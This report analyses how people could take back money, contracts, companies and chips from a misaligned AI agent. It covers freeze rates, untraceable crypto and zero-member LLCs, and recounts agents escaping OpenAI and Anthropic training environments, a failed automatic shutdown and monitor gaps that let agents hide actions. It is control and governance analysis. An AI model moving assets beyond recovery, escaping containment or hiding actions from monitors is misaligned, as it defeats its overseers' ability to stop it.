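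The best figures on how often this works come from the Internet Crime Complaint Center, the FBI office that collects reports of online fraud. Its Recovery Asset Team takes the details of a fraudulent transfer from the victim's complaint and asks the receiving bank to freeze the account. If the money has moved on, the team asks the next bank. For payments abroad, it works with foreign police and with FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) gives the team's overall results, and the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* gives the losses for domestic cases. The international losses below are the overall losses minus the domestic losses.

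| Destination of the money, 2025 | Incidents | Attempted theft | Frozen | Share frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US accounts | 3,574 | $833 million | $507 million | 61% |
| Foreign accounts | 326 | $331 million | $172 million | 52% |
| All | 3,900 | $1,164 million | $679 million | 58% |

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*, reported losses from cyber-enabled crime came to about $21 billion in 2025, so the team tried to stop less than 6% of the money. The team needs a complaint with full bank details, and victims who notice late or paid in tokens may have nothing useful to give it. The 58% success rate therefore covers only transfers reported in a usable form.

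The FBI tells victims that "time is of the essence", but its summary of the team's results doesn't break them down by how long victims waited to report. The closest thing to a threshold is 72 hours. FinCEN's programme for money sent abroad has had more success when victims reported the transfer within that time, according to the accounting firm Schneider Downs. The firm also quotes an FBI official who put the FBI team's success rate at 74% in fiscal year 2021. The fall since then may be partly due to a change in the crimes. The FBI now sees more account takeovers, in which a thief can send 50 or more payments to different accounts at several banks at once.

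Who asks for the money back also matters. In August 2025 a group of home buyers sent more than $449,000 to an impostor. They told their bank, and their lawyers tried unsuccessfully to reach the receiving bank. When the FBI's team contacted the receiving bank, the full amount was still in the account. In another case, a freeze helped a later victim. The team had frozen an account in March, and in April an Oregon city government sent more than $6 million to it. The receiving bank was already suspicious and queried the payment, and the city's bank recalled it.

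Freezing money (revocation) is separate from returning it to the victim (restoration). FinCEN received reports of $362.6 million in fiscal year 2025. Its partners froze $182.2 million, and $95.5 million of that went back to victims within the year, or about 26% of what they had reported. The amount frozen is the relevant figure for someone trying to disarm an AI system, because the system can no longer spend that money, even if a court takes two more years to decide who owns it.

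All of these cases are human frauds, but they are the best available guide because nobody has published comparable figures for AI agents and a bank follows the same steps whoever sent the payment. An agent might split the money faster than a human thief, making it harder to recover. A bank might also hesitate to treat a payment as fraud if the company had authorised the agent to make payments. But a human thief usually has an account ready under a false or borrowed name, and an agent would have to get one.

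### Tokens with an issuer and tokens without one

A blockchain records how many tokens belong to each address, a string of characters similar to an account number. Anyone with the address's private key, a secret number, can sign an instruction to send the tokens elsewhere.

Some tokens have an issuer that can freeze them. Tether and Circle, for example, issue tokens that they promise to redeem for dollars. The program that runs such a token includes a list of blocked addresses and rejects any transfer from an address that the issuer has added, so the private key can no longer move those tokens. Freezing works anywhere in the world, but the issuer has to act before the holder swaps the tokens for something else, which can take less than a minute.

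Bitcoin and ether, the main currency of the Ethereum blockchain, have no issuer. Unlike the credentials for the agent's other accounts, a private key can't be cancelled. A company that has a copy of the key can move the tokens to a new address before the agent does, but without a copy it can only see where the tokens are, not move them.

The largest test so far began in February 2025, when hackers stole about $1.5 billion, mostly in ether, from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. US authorities attribute the theft to North Korea's Lazarus Group. According to figures from Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, published by the news site ForkLog (2025), the thieves had converted 83% of the ether into bitcoin by 4 March and spread it over 6,954 addresses. Investigators could still trace 77% of the money but had lost track of 20%, and exchanges and other companies had frozen 3%. Zhou's figures for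 21 April, in a second ForkLog report (2025), were 68.6% traceable, 27.6% untraceable and 3.8% frozen. The Defiant's *Over 60% of Assets Stolen in Bybit’s $1.5 Billion Hack Have Gone Dark* puts the untraceable amount higher, at more than $868 million.

Investigators of the Bybit heist could follow most of the stolen money for weeks because the ledger is public, but they couldn't freeze it until the thieves brought it to a business that could refuse them. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* identifies only three main stages of the laundering at which anyone could freeze the money, including its conversion into bitcoin. It also describes how the thieves made thousands of transactions to overwhelm the people watching.

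Bybit (2026) reported on 8 August 2026 that it had recovered about $48.4 million and that more than 28 exchanges and custodians had frozen over $30.5 million. Together, these sums are about 5% of what the thieves had taken nearly 18 months earlier. A US court has ordered the unidentified holders not to move certain stolen assets. North Korean hackers seem unlikely to obey, so the order will mostly matter where an exchange or custodian controls the key.

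One type of stolen token had an issuer, mETH Protocol, which stopped a withdrawal and recovered 15,000 tokens, then worth about $43 million. If Bybit's recovery total includes these tokens, they make up almost nine-tenths of it.

### When Ethereum rewrote its ledger

People can in principle take back even ether if enough of those who run the ledger agree to change it, as they did in 2016. On 17 June that year, an attacker used a flaw in the program that ran The DAO, an investment fund on Ethereum, to move about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million, into a separate pool.

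The fund's rules prevented the attacker from withdrawing the ether from this pool for several weeks. The community spent that time debating what to do. Developers then wrote a new version of the Ethereum software with a rule that moved the fund's ether to a program that paid refunds to investors. The rule took effect on 20 July, and most of the people and businesses running Ethereum adopted the new version.

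Some refused to switch to the new version because they thought a ledger that a majority could edit was no better than a bank. They kept running the old version, which became a separate currency called Ethereum Classic, and the theft was never reversed on that ledger. Reversing it on the other ledger required new software, the agreement of most of a worldwide community, and a delay that held the money in one place.

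After the Bybit theft, some people called for Ethereum to reverse it, as it had reversed an earlier theft. Ethereum developers refused because the stolen ether was already moving through exchanges and other programs. A reversal would also have undone honest trades that depended on that ether, the same cascade that Korth, Levy and Silberschatz described in databases. An AI agent that spent its ether quickly would create the same problem, and the sum would probably be too small for the community to consider a reversal.

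### Programs that nobody can alter

The DAO ran on a smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain that runs automatically when someone sends it a request. The developers of a smart contract may keep the power to change it. If they give up that power, no one can reclaim it.

Tornado Cash is a set of such programs that make ether hard to trace. A user puts, say, 100 ether into a pool, receives a password and later withdraws 100 ether to a different address. If thousands of people use the pool, an observer can't easily match deposits with withdrawals. In 2020 the developers gave up control of the pools in a public ceremony with more than 1,100 participants.

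In August 2022 the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, partly because North Korean hackers were using it to launder money. Americans could no longer legally deal with it, but its pools kept running for anyone with an internet connection. Willett (2024) wrote in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, his opinion for a federal appeals court, that the sanctions did not block the North Koreans from retrieving their assets. The court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its authority because the unalterable programs weren't "property" under the sanctions law. It reasoned that property must be capable of being owned, and nobody could exclude anyone else from using the programs.

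The U.S. Department of the Treasury chose not to appeal, according to Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025). In its *Notice* (2025), the department told the trial court that it had removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on 21 March. The ruling covers only programs that nobody can alter. Willett noted that developers who have kept control of a program could disconnect it to comply with sanctions, so a government still has someone to give orders to.

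Prosecutors pursued the developers instead, including Roman Storm, who can't switch the pools off. In August 2025 a jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions violations. Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm* reports that prosecutors asked for an October 2026 retrial on those charges.

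The sanctions were a large-scale example of what Han and Boyle call "operable but ineffective", though they may have had some effect. A pool hides money only if many people use it, so scaring away honest users makes the remaining money easier to trace. If a misaligned agent put its tokens into a pool with few other users, investigators would have a better chance of tracing them when they left. They would still need someone at the receiving end who could freeze the tokens.

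### AI agents with wallets

Some AI agents already have money of their own in the practical sense that they can send it without asking anyone. In 2025 Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Customers paid through Venmo, which can suspend any account, and for a while Claude told them to pay into an account it had made up. The people in charge could easily have stopped the payments, and Claude had no way to hold the money without them.

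Agents with blockchain wallets are harder to stop. In March 2025 an intruder got into the control panel of aixbt, an agent that comments on cryptocurrency markets, and made it send 55.5 ether, worth about $106,000. Its operators changed the keys and reported the thief's address to exchanges. They could protect what was left in the wallet, but only an exchange could have frozen the stolen ether, and only if the thief had deposited it there. In February 2026 another trading agent, Lobstar Wilde, sent a stranger tokens with a paper value of about $250,000, apparently by mistake. Its developer could not take them back either.

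In February 2026, the cryptocurrency company Coinbase launched wallets for AI agents that keep the private keys in Coinbase's own secure systems and let the owner set spending limits. The agent requests a payment and Coinbase's systems sign it, so Coinbase can refuse payments much as a bank can, even for a token with no issuer. It loses that control over a token once the agent sends it to an address outside Coinbase.

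### What the money has bought

An agent that has spent money may still hold what it bought. If the freight agent pays 100,000 dollars in advance for rented chips, recovering the payment and ending the agent's use of the chips are separate tasks. The supplier may have a right to keep money it accepted honestly, and the chips will run until the supplier stops them. The company should therefore ask the supplier to stop the chips before it argues about a refund.

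Humans cannot take back some of the things an AI system buys. If a system paid a consultant for a list of people who rent out computers without asking questions, it would still have that information after the consultant returned the fee. Money is also one of the easiest ways for a system to replace holdings it has lost.

Human thieves usually want to turn stolen tokens into dollars, and investigators wait for them at the exchanges where they do it. But an AI agent may want only computing power, and some providers accept tokens directly, so it could spend the tokens without using an exchange.

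### The freight agent's 2.5 million dollars

Suppose the agent starts moving money out on Monday morning. As in the earlier example, the company needs 26 hours to notice, decide and have the bank block the agent. The bank allows transfers of up to 200,000 dollars a day, so the agent sends 400,000 dollars to other US accounts over two days. It also swaps all its tokens for ether and sends the ether to an address the company doesn't control. The sums are invented, and the last column uses the rates from the FBI's domestic cases and from Bybit.

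| Where the money is after 26 hours | Amount | Who can still stop it | Amount people might freeze or recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's bank account | $1,600,000 | The company and its bank | $1,600,000 |
| Other US bank accounts | $400,000 | The receiving banks | $244,000 |
| Ether at an outside address | $500,000 | Whoever has the key, or an exchange that receives it | $25,000 |

The company would lose about 631,000 dollars, and three-quarters of the loss would come from the tokens, which were a fifth of the money. These rates are averages over very different cases, so the real result could be much better or worse. Without the daily limit, the agent could have sent out the whole 2 million on Monday morning, and at the same rate the company would have lost 780,000 dollars from the bank account instead of 156,000.

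The company could have protected the tokens too, by leaving them with a custodian or by using an address that requires signatures from two keys and keeping one key itself. The agent could then propose payments but not make them alone. But someone would have to sign every payment, or set a limit below which a program signs automatically, and the company may have given the agent the only key to avoid that work.

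A company can take back money in an account it controls about as easily as it can take back a credential. Money may be impossible to recover once it is in tokens that have no issuer and are under a key that people can't get, or once a payment has left the last bank willing to hold it. An agent can turn recoverable money into unrecoverable money by buying such tokens, but the bank has to release the money first. A low daily limit on the account therefore protects the company even when nobody is watching.

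## Contracts, companies and other legal claims

A bank balance is a legal claim, since the bank owes its customer the money. The freight company's 120 supplier contracts are also claims, because each gives the company a right to tyres, fuel or storage and gives a supplier a right to payment. Such rights exist only because courts and legislatures recognise them, and a court can cancel them, so it is odd that the common ranking puts legal claims among the hardest holdings to recover.

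### Who owns a claim that an AI system uses

As of late 2026, no US state treats an AI system as a legal person, so a system can't own property or sue in its own name. A company or person has to hold a contract for it, as with its other holdings. If the holder stops acting on the system's output, the system can no longer use the contract, but the contract continues.

Some US states have tried to keep AI from gaining legal personhood. The Idaho Legislature's 2022 law *Personhood Status* denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". The Utah Legislature (2024) barred government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI. North Dakota often appears on the same list, but Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, points out that its law only defines "person" for interpreting other statutes. Tennessee also uses a definition, and according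 to FastDemocracy, a bill-tracking site, "person" in the state's code has excluded AI, software and machines since April 2026.

Other states have not got that far. Oklahoma's House passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 (The Regulatory Review, *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, 2026), but it stalled in the Senate (HPPR, *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*, 2026). Ohio's House Bill 469 would stop AI systems from owning property or holding a leadership position in a business (Strohacker, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, 2025). Its sponsor, Thad Claggett, who chairs the House technology committee, said in November that none of the AI bills there was ready for a vote (News 5 Cleveland, *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*), and any bill that Ohio hasn't enacted by 31 December dies.

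Ohio's clause on leadership matters because the laws already in force deny personhood to software but not to companies that software runs. Liebman cites Linda Halsey, who argues that Idaho should repeal its ban on AI personhood because the ban conflicts with the personhood of corporations that AI operates.

### Contracts that an agent makes

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), a model law that every US state except New York has adopted, lets computer programs form contracts even if no human reads the terms or knows about the deal. The federal E-SIGN Act (2000) has a similar rule, provided the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. So if the freight agent orders 400 tyres without anyone at the company knowing, the company normally owes the supplier the price.

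Companies have tried to blame their software for its mistakes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that passengers could claim a bereavement discount after buying a ticket. Air Canada argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. The case is famous for such a small claim, but the tribunal decided it on negligent misrepresentation, not contract, and the decision doesn't bind other courts.

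Under a California statute in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026).

Singapore's Court of Appeal considered contracts between programs in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). A fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange led to trades at about 250 times the market rate, in favour of a trader called B2C2. Quoine reversed them the next day. The court held that Quoine had broken its contract by doing so, even though it had the technical power to reverse the trades. The majority asked what B2C2's programmer had known when he wrote the trading program, and found that he had not been exploiting anyone's mistake.

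A test based on the programmer's knowledge suits an AI agent badly, because no programmer decides in advance what price the agent will accept. Courts will have to look at someone else's knowledge, perhaps the operator's, and few have yet had to decide whose.

Whatever they decide, switching the agent off doesn't cancel the company's obligations. The suppliers dealt with the company, and the company still exists.

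### How courts undo a transfer

A void contract, such as an agreement to commit murder, never had any legal effect. A voidable contract is valid until the wronged party cancels, or rescinds, it. Most contracts obtained by fraud are voidable, so the victim has to notice the fraud and rescind the contract.

Two other ways to take back property don't depend on a contract between the parties. Creditors can recover property that a debtor gave away to keep it from them, or sold too cheaply while insolvent. Governments can confiscate property connected with a crime. The table gives a simplified version of the usual US rules.

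| Route | Who can use it | What they must show | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescission | The wronged party | Fraud, or certain serious mistakes | Promptly after discovering the problem |
| Recovery of a fraudulent transfer | Creditors of whoever gave the property away | Intent to cheat creditors, or an unfair price while insolvent | Usually four years, sometimes longer if the debtor hid it |
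| Civil forfeiture | The government | That the property came from a crime or, for some crimes, helped to commit it | Usually five years from discovery of the crime |

In civil forfeiture, the government sues the property itself, as in *United States v. $124,700 in U.S. Currency*, so prosecutors don't have to find a human defendant. This could make it useful against a misaligned system, but prosecutors must still prove a crime, which may be difficult if no human intended one.

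A company has days to recall a bank payment such as a wire, but often has years to sue over it. All three routes share a weakness in that they protect honest people who have since paid for the property.

### The buyer who paid in good faith

Someone who obtains goods by fraud has voidable title, meaning ownership the victim can cancel. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods in every US state except Louisiana, that person can still pass full ownership to a buyer who pays for the goods and doesn't know about the fraud. Without this rule, buyers would have to investigate how every previous owner got the goods. Settlement finality protects people who receive payments for much the same reason.

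Suppose the freight agent also sells the company's surplus equipment, and it sells four forklifts worth 80,000 dollars to a trading firm on 30 days' credit. The agent has persuaded the firm's owner to help, and he never intends to pay.

| Day | Event | Can the company recover the forklifts? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The trading firm collects them | Yes, by rescinding the sale |
| 12 | A farm buys them from the firm for 76,000 dollars, unaware of the fraud | No |
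| 31 | The company notices that the firm hasn't paid | No |

The freight company lost the forklifts for good 19 days before it noticed anything wrong. It can still sue the trading firm for the price. But if the firm spent the $76,000 on day 13 to rent AI chips at a fair price from a provider that suspected nothing, the provider keeps the money. If the firm had instead given the money to a friend, the freight company, as a creditor, could recover it from the friend.

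If a thief had stolen the forklifts, the company could reclaim them even from the farm, because in US law a thief has no ownership to pass on. An agent that wanted to keep property out of the original owner's reach would therefore do better to trick the owner into selling it than to steal it, and better still to resell it quickly. Italian law protects an honest buyer even when the goods were stolen.

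### Companies with no human members

An AI system could avoid relying on its operator if it had a company to itself. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, argued that existing American law might already allow this. A limited liability company, or LLC, is a legal person separate from its owners, who are called members, and their operating agreement can set almost any rules for running it. Bayern's method has four steps:

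1. A human founds an LLC and is its only member.
2. The human adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC does whatever a particular program decides.
3. The human puts property into the LLC.
4. The human resigns, leaving a company with property, a program in control and no members.

The company can then own things, make contracts and sue. The program still has no legal rights, but it no longer needs any.

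Many statutes dissolve an LLC that has had no members for a certain time, commonly 90 days. Bayern thinks the operating agreement can override this rule in some states. A founder could also try having two LLCs own each other, so that each LLC's only member is the other. Scherer (2019), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, doubts that courts would accept such a reading of laws that legislators wrote with human businesses in mind. No court seems to have ruled on the point. The founder must also be willing to give the company away, which a person under an AI system's influence might be.

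In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) warns about companies controlled by software. He expects them to do best in crime, because they have no human for the police to arrest. He doubts that governments could stop them, because a company can move its registration to another state or country, and places that earn registration fees compete to have the loosest rules. Governments also often don't know who controls the companies they register, so they can't tell when no human does. In March 2025 the United States made this problem worse when FinCEN exempted companies formed in the country from having to report their owners.

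A court can still end such a company. In Delaware, the attorney general can ask the Court of Chancery to cancel an LLC's certificate if the company has abused its legal powers, and a state can also cancel a company that stops paying its fees. In some states, only a member can file the ordinary petition to dissolve an LLC, which is a problem if the LLC has none. Dissolution doesn't wipe out the company's debts, because its creditors have the first claim on any remaining assets.

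The system may also have prepared a replacement. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026), Claudio Zucca points out that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so owners could split one business among many companies with little capital. A court that dissolved one of 500 such companies would achieve very little. Zucca adds that many such entities would run on the same model, so one defect could cause harm through all of them at once.

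A draft Delaware bill would create the "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, which an AI agent would manage and which could own property and sue. According to WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’: Delaware pursues AI-run companies initiative*, an AIC would have a single member, either a person or an entity, who must keep it adequately funded. The member would be liable for the AIC's debts only if they underfunded it or used it for fraud or to break the law. Lawmakers are expected to consider the bill in January 2027, and the draft of the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) requires three-fifths of each house to approve it.

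The proposal's sponsors, Delaware's secretary of state and the chief executive of the software company Norm Ai, argued in Fortune (2026) that a legal identity makes an AI agent easier to hold responsible. They have a point about revocation, because a registered company with a named member and a compulsory activity log is easier to find than a program that works through borrowed accounts. The AICs would also start in a trial scheme under a committee that includes the state's attorney general and chief justice, according to PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents*. But an AIC's member may be another company, so there could be several companies between an AIC and the nearest human. Christopher Bruner, a business law professor at the University of Georgia, told WHYY that the plan has no overall system for dealing with the harm AI-run companies could cause.

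In May 2026, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, sent his congress a bill for "non-human" companies in which human shareholders would be optional. The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied by asking who would go to prison. Lopušek's Slovak blog post *Neľudská osoba* describes the exchange and adds that the bill's text still requires a human administrator and keeps directors liable. If so, the bill is much closer to Delaware's plan than to Bayern's.

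### The case for property that people can't cancel

Salib and Goldstein (2024) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that in some circumstances people would be safer if they couldn't take away an AI system's legal claims. The discussion above assumes that people should be able to do so.

In this scenario, AI systems have goals of their own and enough ability to threaten people. People can switch such a system off or retrain it at any time, so a system that expects this has a reason to attack first. People who foresee that have a reason to attack even sooner. The table uses invented numbers to show how well the system does in each case. People face the same choice about whether to attack the system.

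| | People leave it alone | People attack it |
|---|---|---|
| The system leaves people alone | 3 | 0 |
| The system attacks | 5 | 1 |

The system gains by attacking, whatever people do. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides end up with a payoff of 1 although both could have had 3.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue over injuries. They think a promise not to harm the systems would not be enough, because neither side would have much reason to believe it. Contracts let both sides gain from trade in small steps, year after year, and a war would end the trade. If this raises the value of mutual peace from, say, 3 to 7, the system now does better by leaving people alone, as long as it expects them to do the same.

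That expectation is why the rights must be hard to cancel. If people could confiscate the system's savings next year, it would discount the 7 back towards 3, and attacking would again be the better choice. Salib and Goldstein therefore need holdings that humans can't easily take back, even though that property makes holdings dangerous elsewhere.

An AI system may have reason to doubt a promise of property rights, because a legislature that grants them can repeal them. Salib and Goldstein answer that societies normally use law to make such promises credible, and that law already protects the property of companies, which aren't human either. Courts also enforce contracts one at a time, so both sides can see early on whether the promises hold.

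Another objection is that trade may stop being worthwhile once AI systems do everything better than people. Salib and Goldstein reply with the economic principle of comparative advantage: even someone who is better at every task gains by buying help with the tasks where their advantage is smallest. This shows that some gain remains, but not that it stays large. If a successful attack were worth 20 to the system instead of 5, a peace worth 7 would not deter it.

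In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) reject AI personhood altogether, calling it "both unjustified and disastrous". Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI. Hoel and Aguirre also point out that current systems are swarm-like. If a system runs as a thousand copies, it is unclear which of them would own the money. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib's proposed A-corp is one answer, because the company would own the money even as copies came and went.

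The harder problem is that people can't tell whether a system prefers trade to war or is waiting until an attack can succeed. Both kinds would use their property to trade, and the second would get richer while it waited. The argument also applies only to systems strong enough to threaten people. The freight company's purchasing agent poses no such threat, so giving it a bank account that nobody can close would not make the company safer.

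### Getting out of 120 contracts

Legal claims are in principle the easiest of an AI system's holdings to take back, because a court or legislature can cancel them without finding a password or a machine. This is often slow, though, because other people have rights in the same contracts. The US Constitution also limits states' power to impair contracts and requires the government to pay for property it takes. The Supreme Court has let states interfere with contracts in emergencies, as when it upheld Minnesota's delay of mortgage foreclosures in 1934.

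The freight company can end its agent's use of all 120 contracts in an afternoon by writing to every supplier that it will no longer honor the agent's orders. Until it hears this, a supplier can probably hold the company to new orders, because it has filled the agent's orders for two years without complaint. At 120 orders a day, waiting two days to send the letters could bind the company to 240 more purchases. The letters work even if the administrators haven't found the missing test key, because a supplier who has read one can't honestly rely on an order the agent sends with that key.

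Ending the contracts themselves takes longer. The groups and figures below are invented.

| Type of contract | Number | Time to end it | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either side may leave with 30 days' notice | 72 | 30 days | One more month of orders |
| Fixed term, with an honest supplier | 40 | At once for a fee, or up to 14 months | About 200,000 dollars if it pays every fee |
| Supplier knowingly helped the agent to pad prices | 6 | One or two years if the supplier goes to court | Legal fees, less any refund |
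| With a company that the agent secretly directs | 2 | The same, once someone finds out | Legal fees and any money already gone |

The company may want to keep most of the first 112 contracts, because it still needs tyres and an honest contract does no harm once humans place the orders. Only the last eight give it a reason to sue, and it must first identify them, perhaps by comparing prices and checking who owns each supplier.

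The two companies the agent directs are the most worrying. The letters stop new orders to them, but they can go on using what they have already received. The freight company can ask a court to freeze their assets and return its money, and the attorney general may be able to have them dissolved. If one of the companies has paid an honest landlord a year's rent for a warehouse, the landlord keeps the rent.

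## Computers and other hardware

Humans can take back most of the chips that AI systems use today, because the chips are in buildings whose owners can switch them off. The common ranking, which puts hardware among the holdings that people may never get back, is wrong about these chips. A court order can dissolve a company, but a chip keeps running until somebody cuts its power or stops sending it work. Every AI system needs chips, so whoever controls them can stop the system without finding its passwords or understanding its goals.

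### Four sources of computing power

A system may run in its developer's own data centres or, like the freight agent, on chips that a customer rents from a cloud company. It may also run on machines owned by a company or private person acting for it, or on other people's computers without their permission. The times in the table are rough judgments, measured from when somebody decides to act.

| Where the system runs | Who can stop it | How | Time after the decision |
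|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's data centres | The developer | Halting the jobs or cutting the power | Seconds to hours |
| Rented chips | The cloud company or its customer | Closing the account | Minutes |
| Machines of someone acting for the system | The owner, or police with a court order | Switching off or seizing the machines | Minutes if the owner agrees, otherwise days to months |
| Hijacked computers | Each computer's owner, or police | Cleaning each computer, or seizing the servers that control them | Often months or years |

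A cloud company knows where each of its chips is and can stop a customer's jobs remotely. But it may see only an account name and a payment card, and not know that an AI system is directing the customer. If a system has rented chips from five companies under five names, each company can stop only the jobs on its own chips. Axios points out that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so unplugging one computer would not shut them down.

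### Why chips are harder to hide than files

A chip is in one place and can't be copied, unlike a file, which can spread to a thousand computers within a day. If police seize ten servers, the AI system has ten fewer, and it can replace them only with machines that have been manufactured and delivered. People can therefore, at least in principle, count chips and track where they go.

Chips also need electricity. A typical AI chip draws about 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power. The freight agent's 64 chips would use about 83 kilowatts, as much as 70 American homes, and would fit in a corner of a warehouse. OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model on more than 100,000 chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At the same rate, 100,000 chips would need 130 megawatts. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* describes a planned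 site in Ohio that would need about 8,000 megawatts and employ 2,500 people permanently, and any government could find a site that large.

Hardware wears out, too. While Meta was training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Meta traced roughly 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. A system that loses its supply of spare parts and technicians will gradually lose a large cluster even if nobody seizes it. A small cluster fails less often, but its chips won't last for decades either.

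### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused part of its own computing twice in 2026 after its agents got out of test and training environments. The pauses affected inference (running an existing model) and reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success).

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI halted inference in its research clusters wherever its most advanced models could run code or reach the internet through tools. It reviewed each job before allowing a restart. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, also announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release.

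| | August pause | September pause |
|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and the largest planned training run | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models |
| What continued | Smaller training runs, other research and customer products | Tests in which agents tried to break out, and apparently customer products |
| When work resumed | After two weeks, but the largest run only on 28 August | 1 October, except for the run that caused the pause |

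OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that on 1 September the company was still holding back some smaller experiments. OpenAI hasn't given a total cost for the pause, but experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) put the computing cost of the investigation alone at $4 million to $15 million. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors.

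The second pause began with a failed automatic shutdown. On 20 September an agent in a training run found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a human acknowledged it 3 minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). But the automatic shutdown didn't work, and Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that this left staff unsure whether to stop the run at all. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours later. That is about five times the 30 minutes that OpenAI's new rule allows for its most serious alerts, although it is unclear whether this alert counted as one.

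OpenAI will never resume that run and plans to train the model again from the start. It also halted other work on its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it restarted training and "internal inference" on 1 October. The word "internal" suggests that customers kept their service during the pause. The 11 days are counted from the incident, but OpenAI decided on the wider pause later, so that pause may have been shorter.

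The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the public learned of the restart only on 23 October. For three weeks, there was no public announcement of whether the pause was still in force. OpenAI has since barred the models from the internet during training.

In November OpenAI announced a faster way to stop its models. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian news report, describes Control Room, a central service that gives every research job its own number. The software that runs a model must get permission from Control Room before it produces an answer, which Control Room denies if staff or a monitor has stopped the job. A stop takes up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores earlier permissions and can keep using them. If Control Room fails, the models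 it covers stop until it works again.

Control Room can block only the jobs that are submitted to it for approval. OpenAI says it constantly checks for models running outside the system. But in October the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses from an earlier review of OpenAI, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this.

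Anthropic also paused parts of its research after its agents' break-ins and had resumed most of it by 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company would start training its next model at least six weeks late, in January. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) quotes him as saying that no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller internal research continues, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Postponing a run is easier than stopping one, so the delay is weaker evidence of control than OpenAI's pauses.

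These cases show that a developer can stop its own chips when it wants to, although, as with credentials, deciding to act takes far longer than acting. But the tests were mild, because nobody has described an agent trying to keep the training runs going, and neither company had to cut off its paying customers.

### Chips that governments have lost track of

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Smugglers have moved many there anyway, which shows that a government can lose track of hardware even when it badly wants to control it. The buyers were human, but some of them could use the chips to run an AI system that other people want to stop.

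In a 2025 report on countering AI chip smuggling, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Nobody can count these chips directly, so the estimate depends on public reports of smuggling and assumptions about how much goes unreported. The median is larger than the number of chips OpenAI says it needed to train Astra, although smuggled chips are scattered and many are older.

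In July 2025, the Financial Times concluded from sales contracts, company filings and interviews that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's restricted chips had reached China in three months. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, replied that building data centres from smuggled parts was a losing proposition because it supports only authorised products. The lack of support may shorten the chips' useful lives, but it doesn't stop them from running now.

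Police recover some illegally exported chips. In December 2025, the US Department of Justice announced a case against a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of chips. The authorities had seized more than $50 million in chips and cash. US police can't collect chips that are already in China, but the Chinese government could seize them much as it could other property.

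### Chips that report their location or need a licence

Governments could find missing chips more easily if the chips reported where they were. In one design, a trusted server sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A slow reply proves much less, since the network may be busy.

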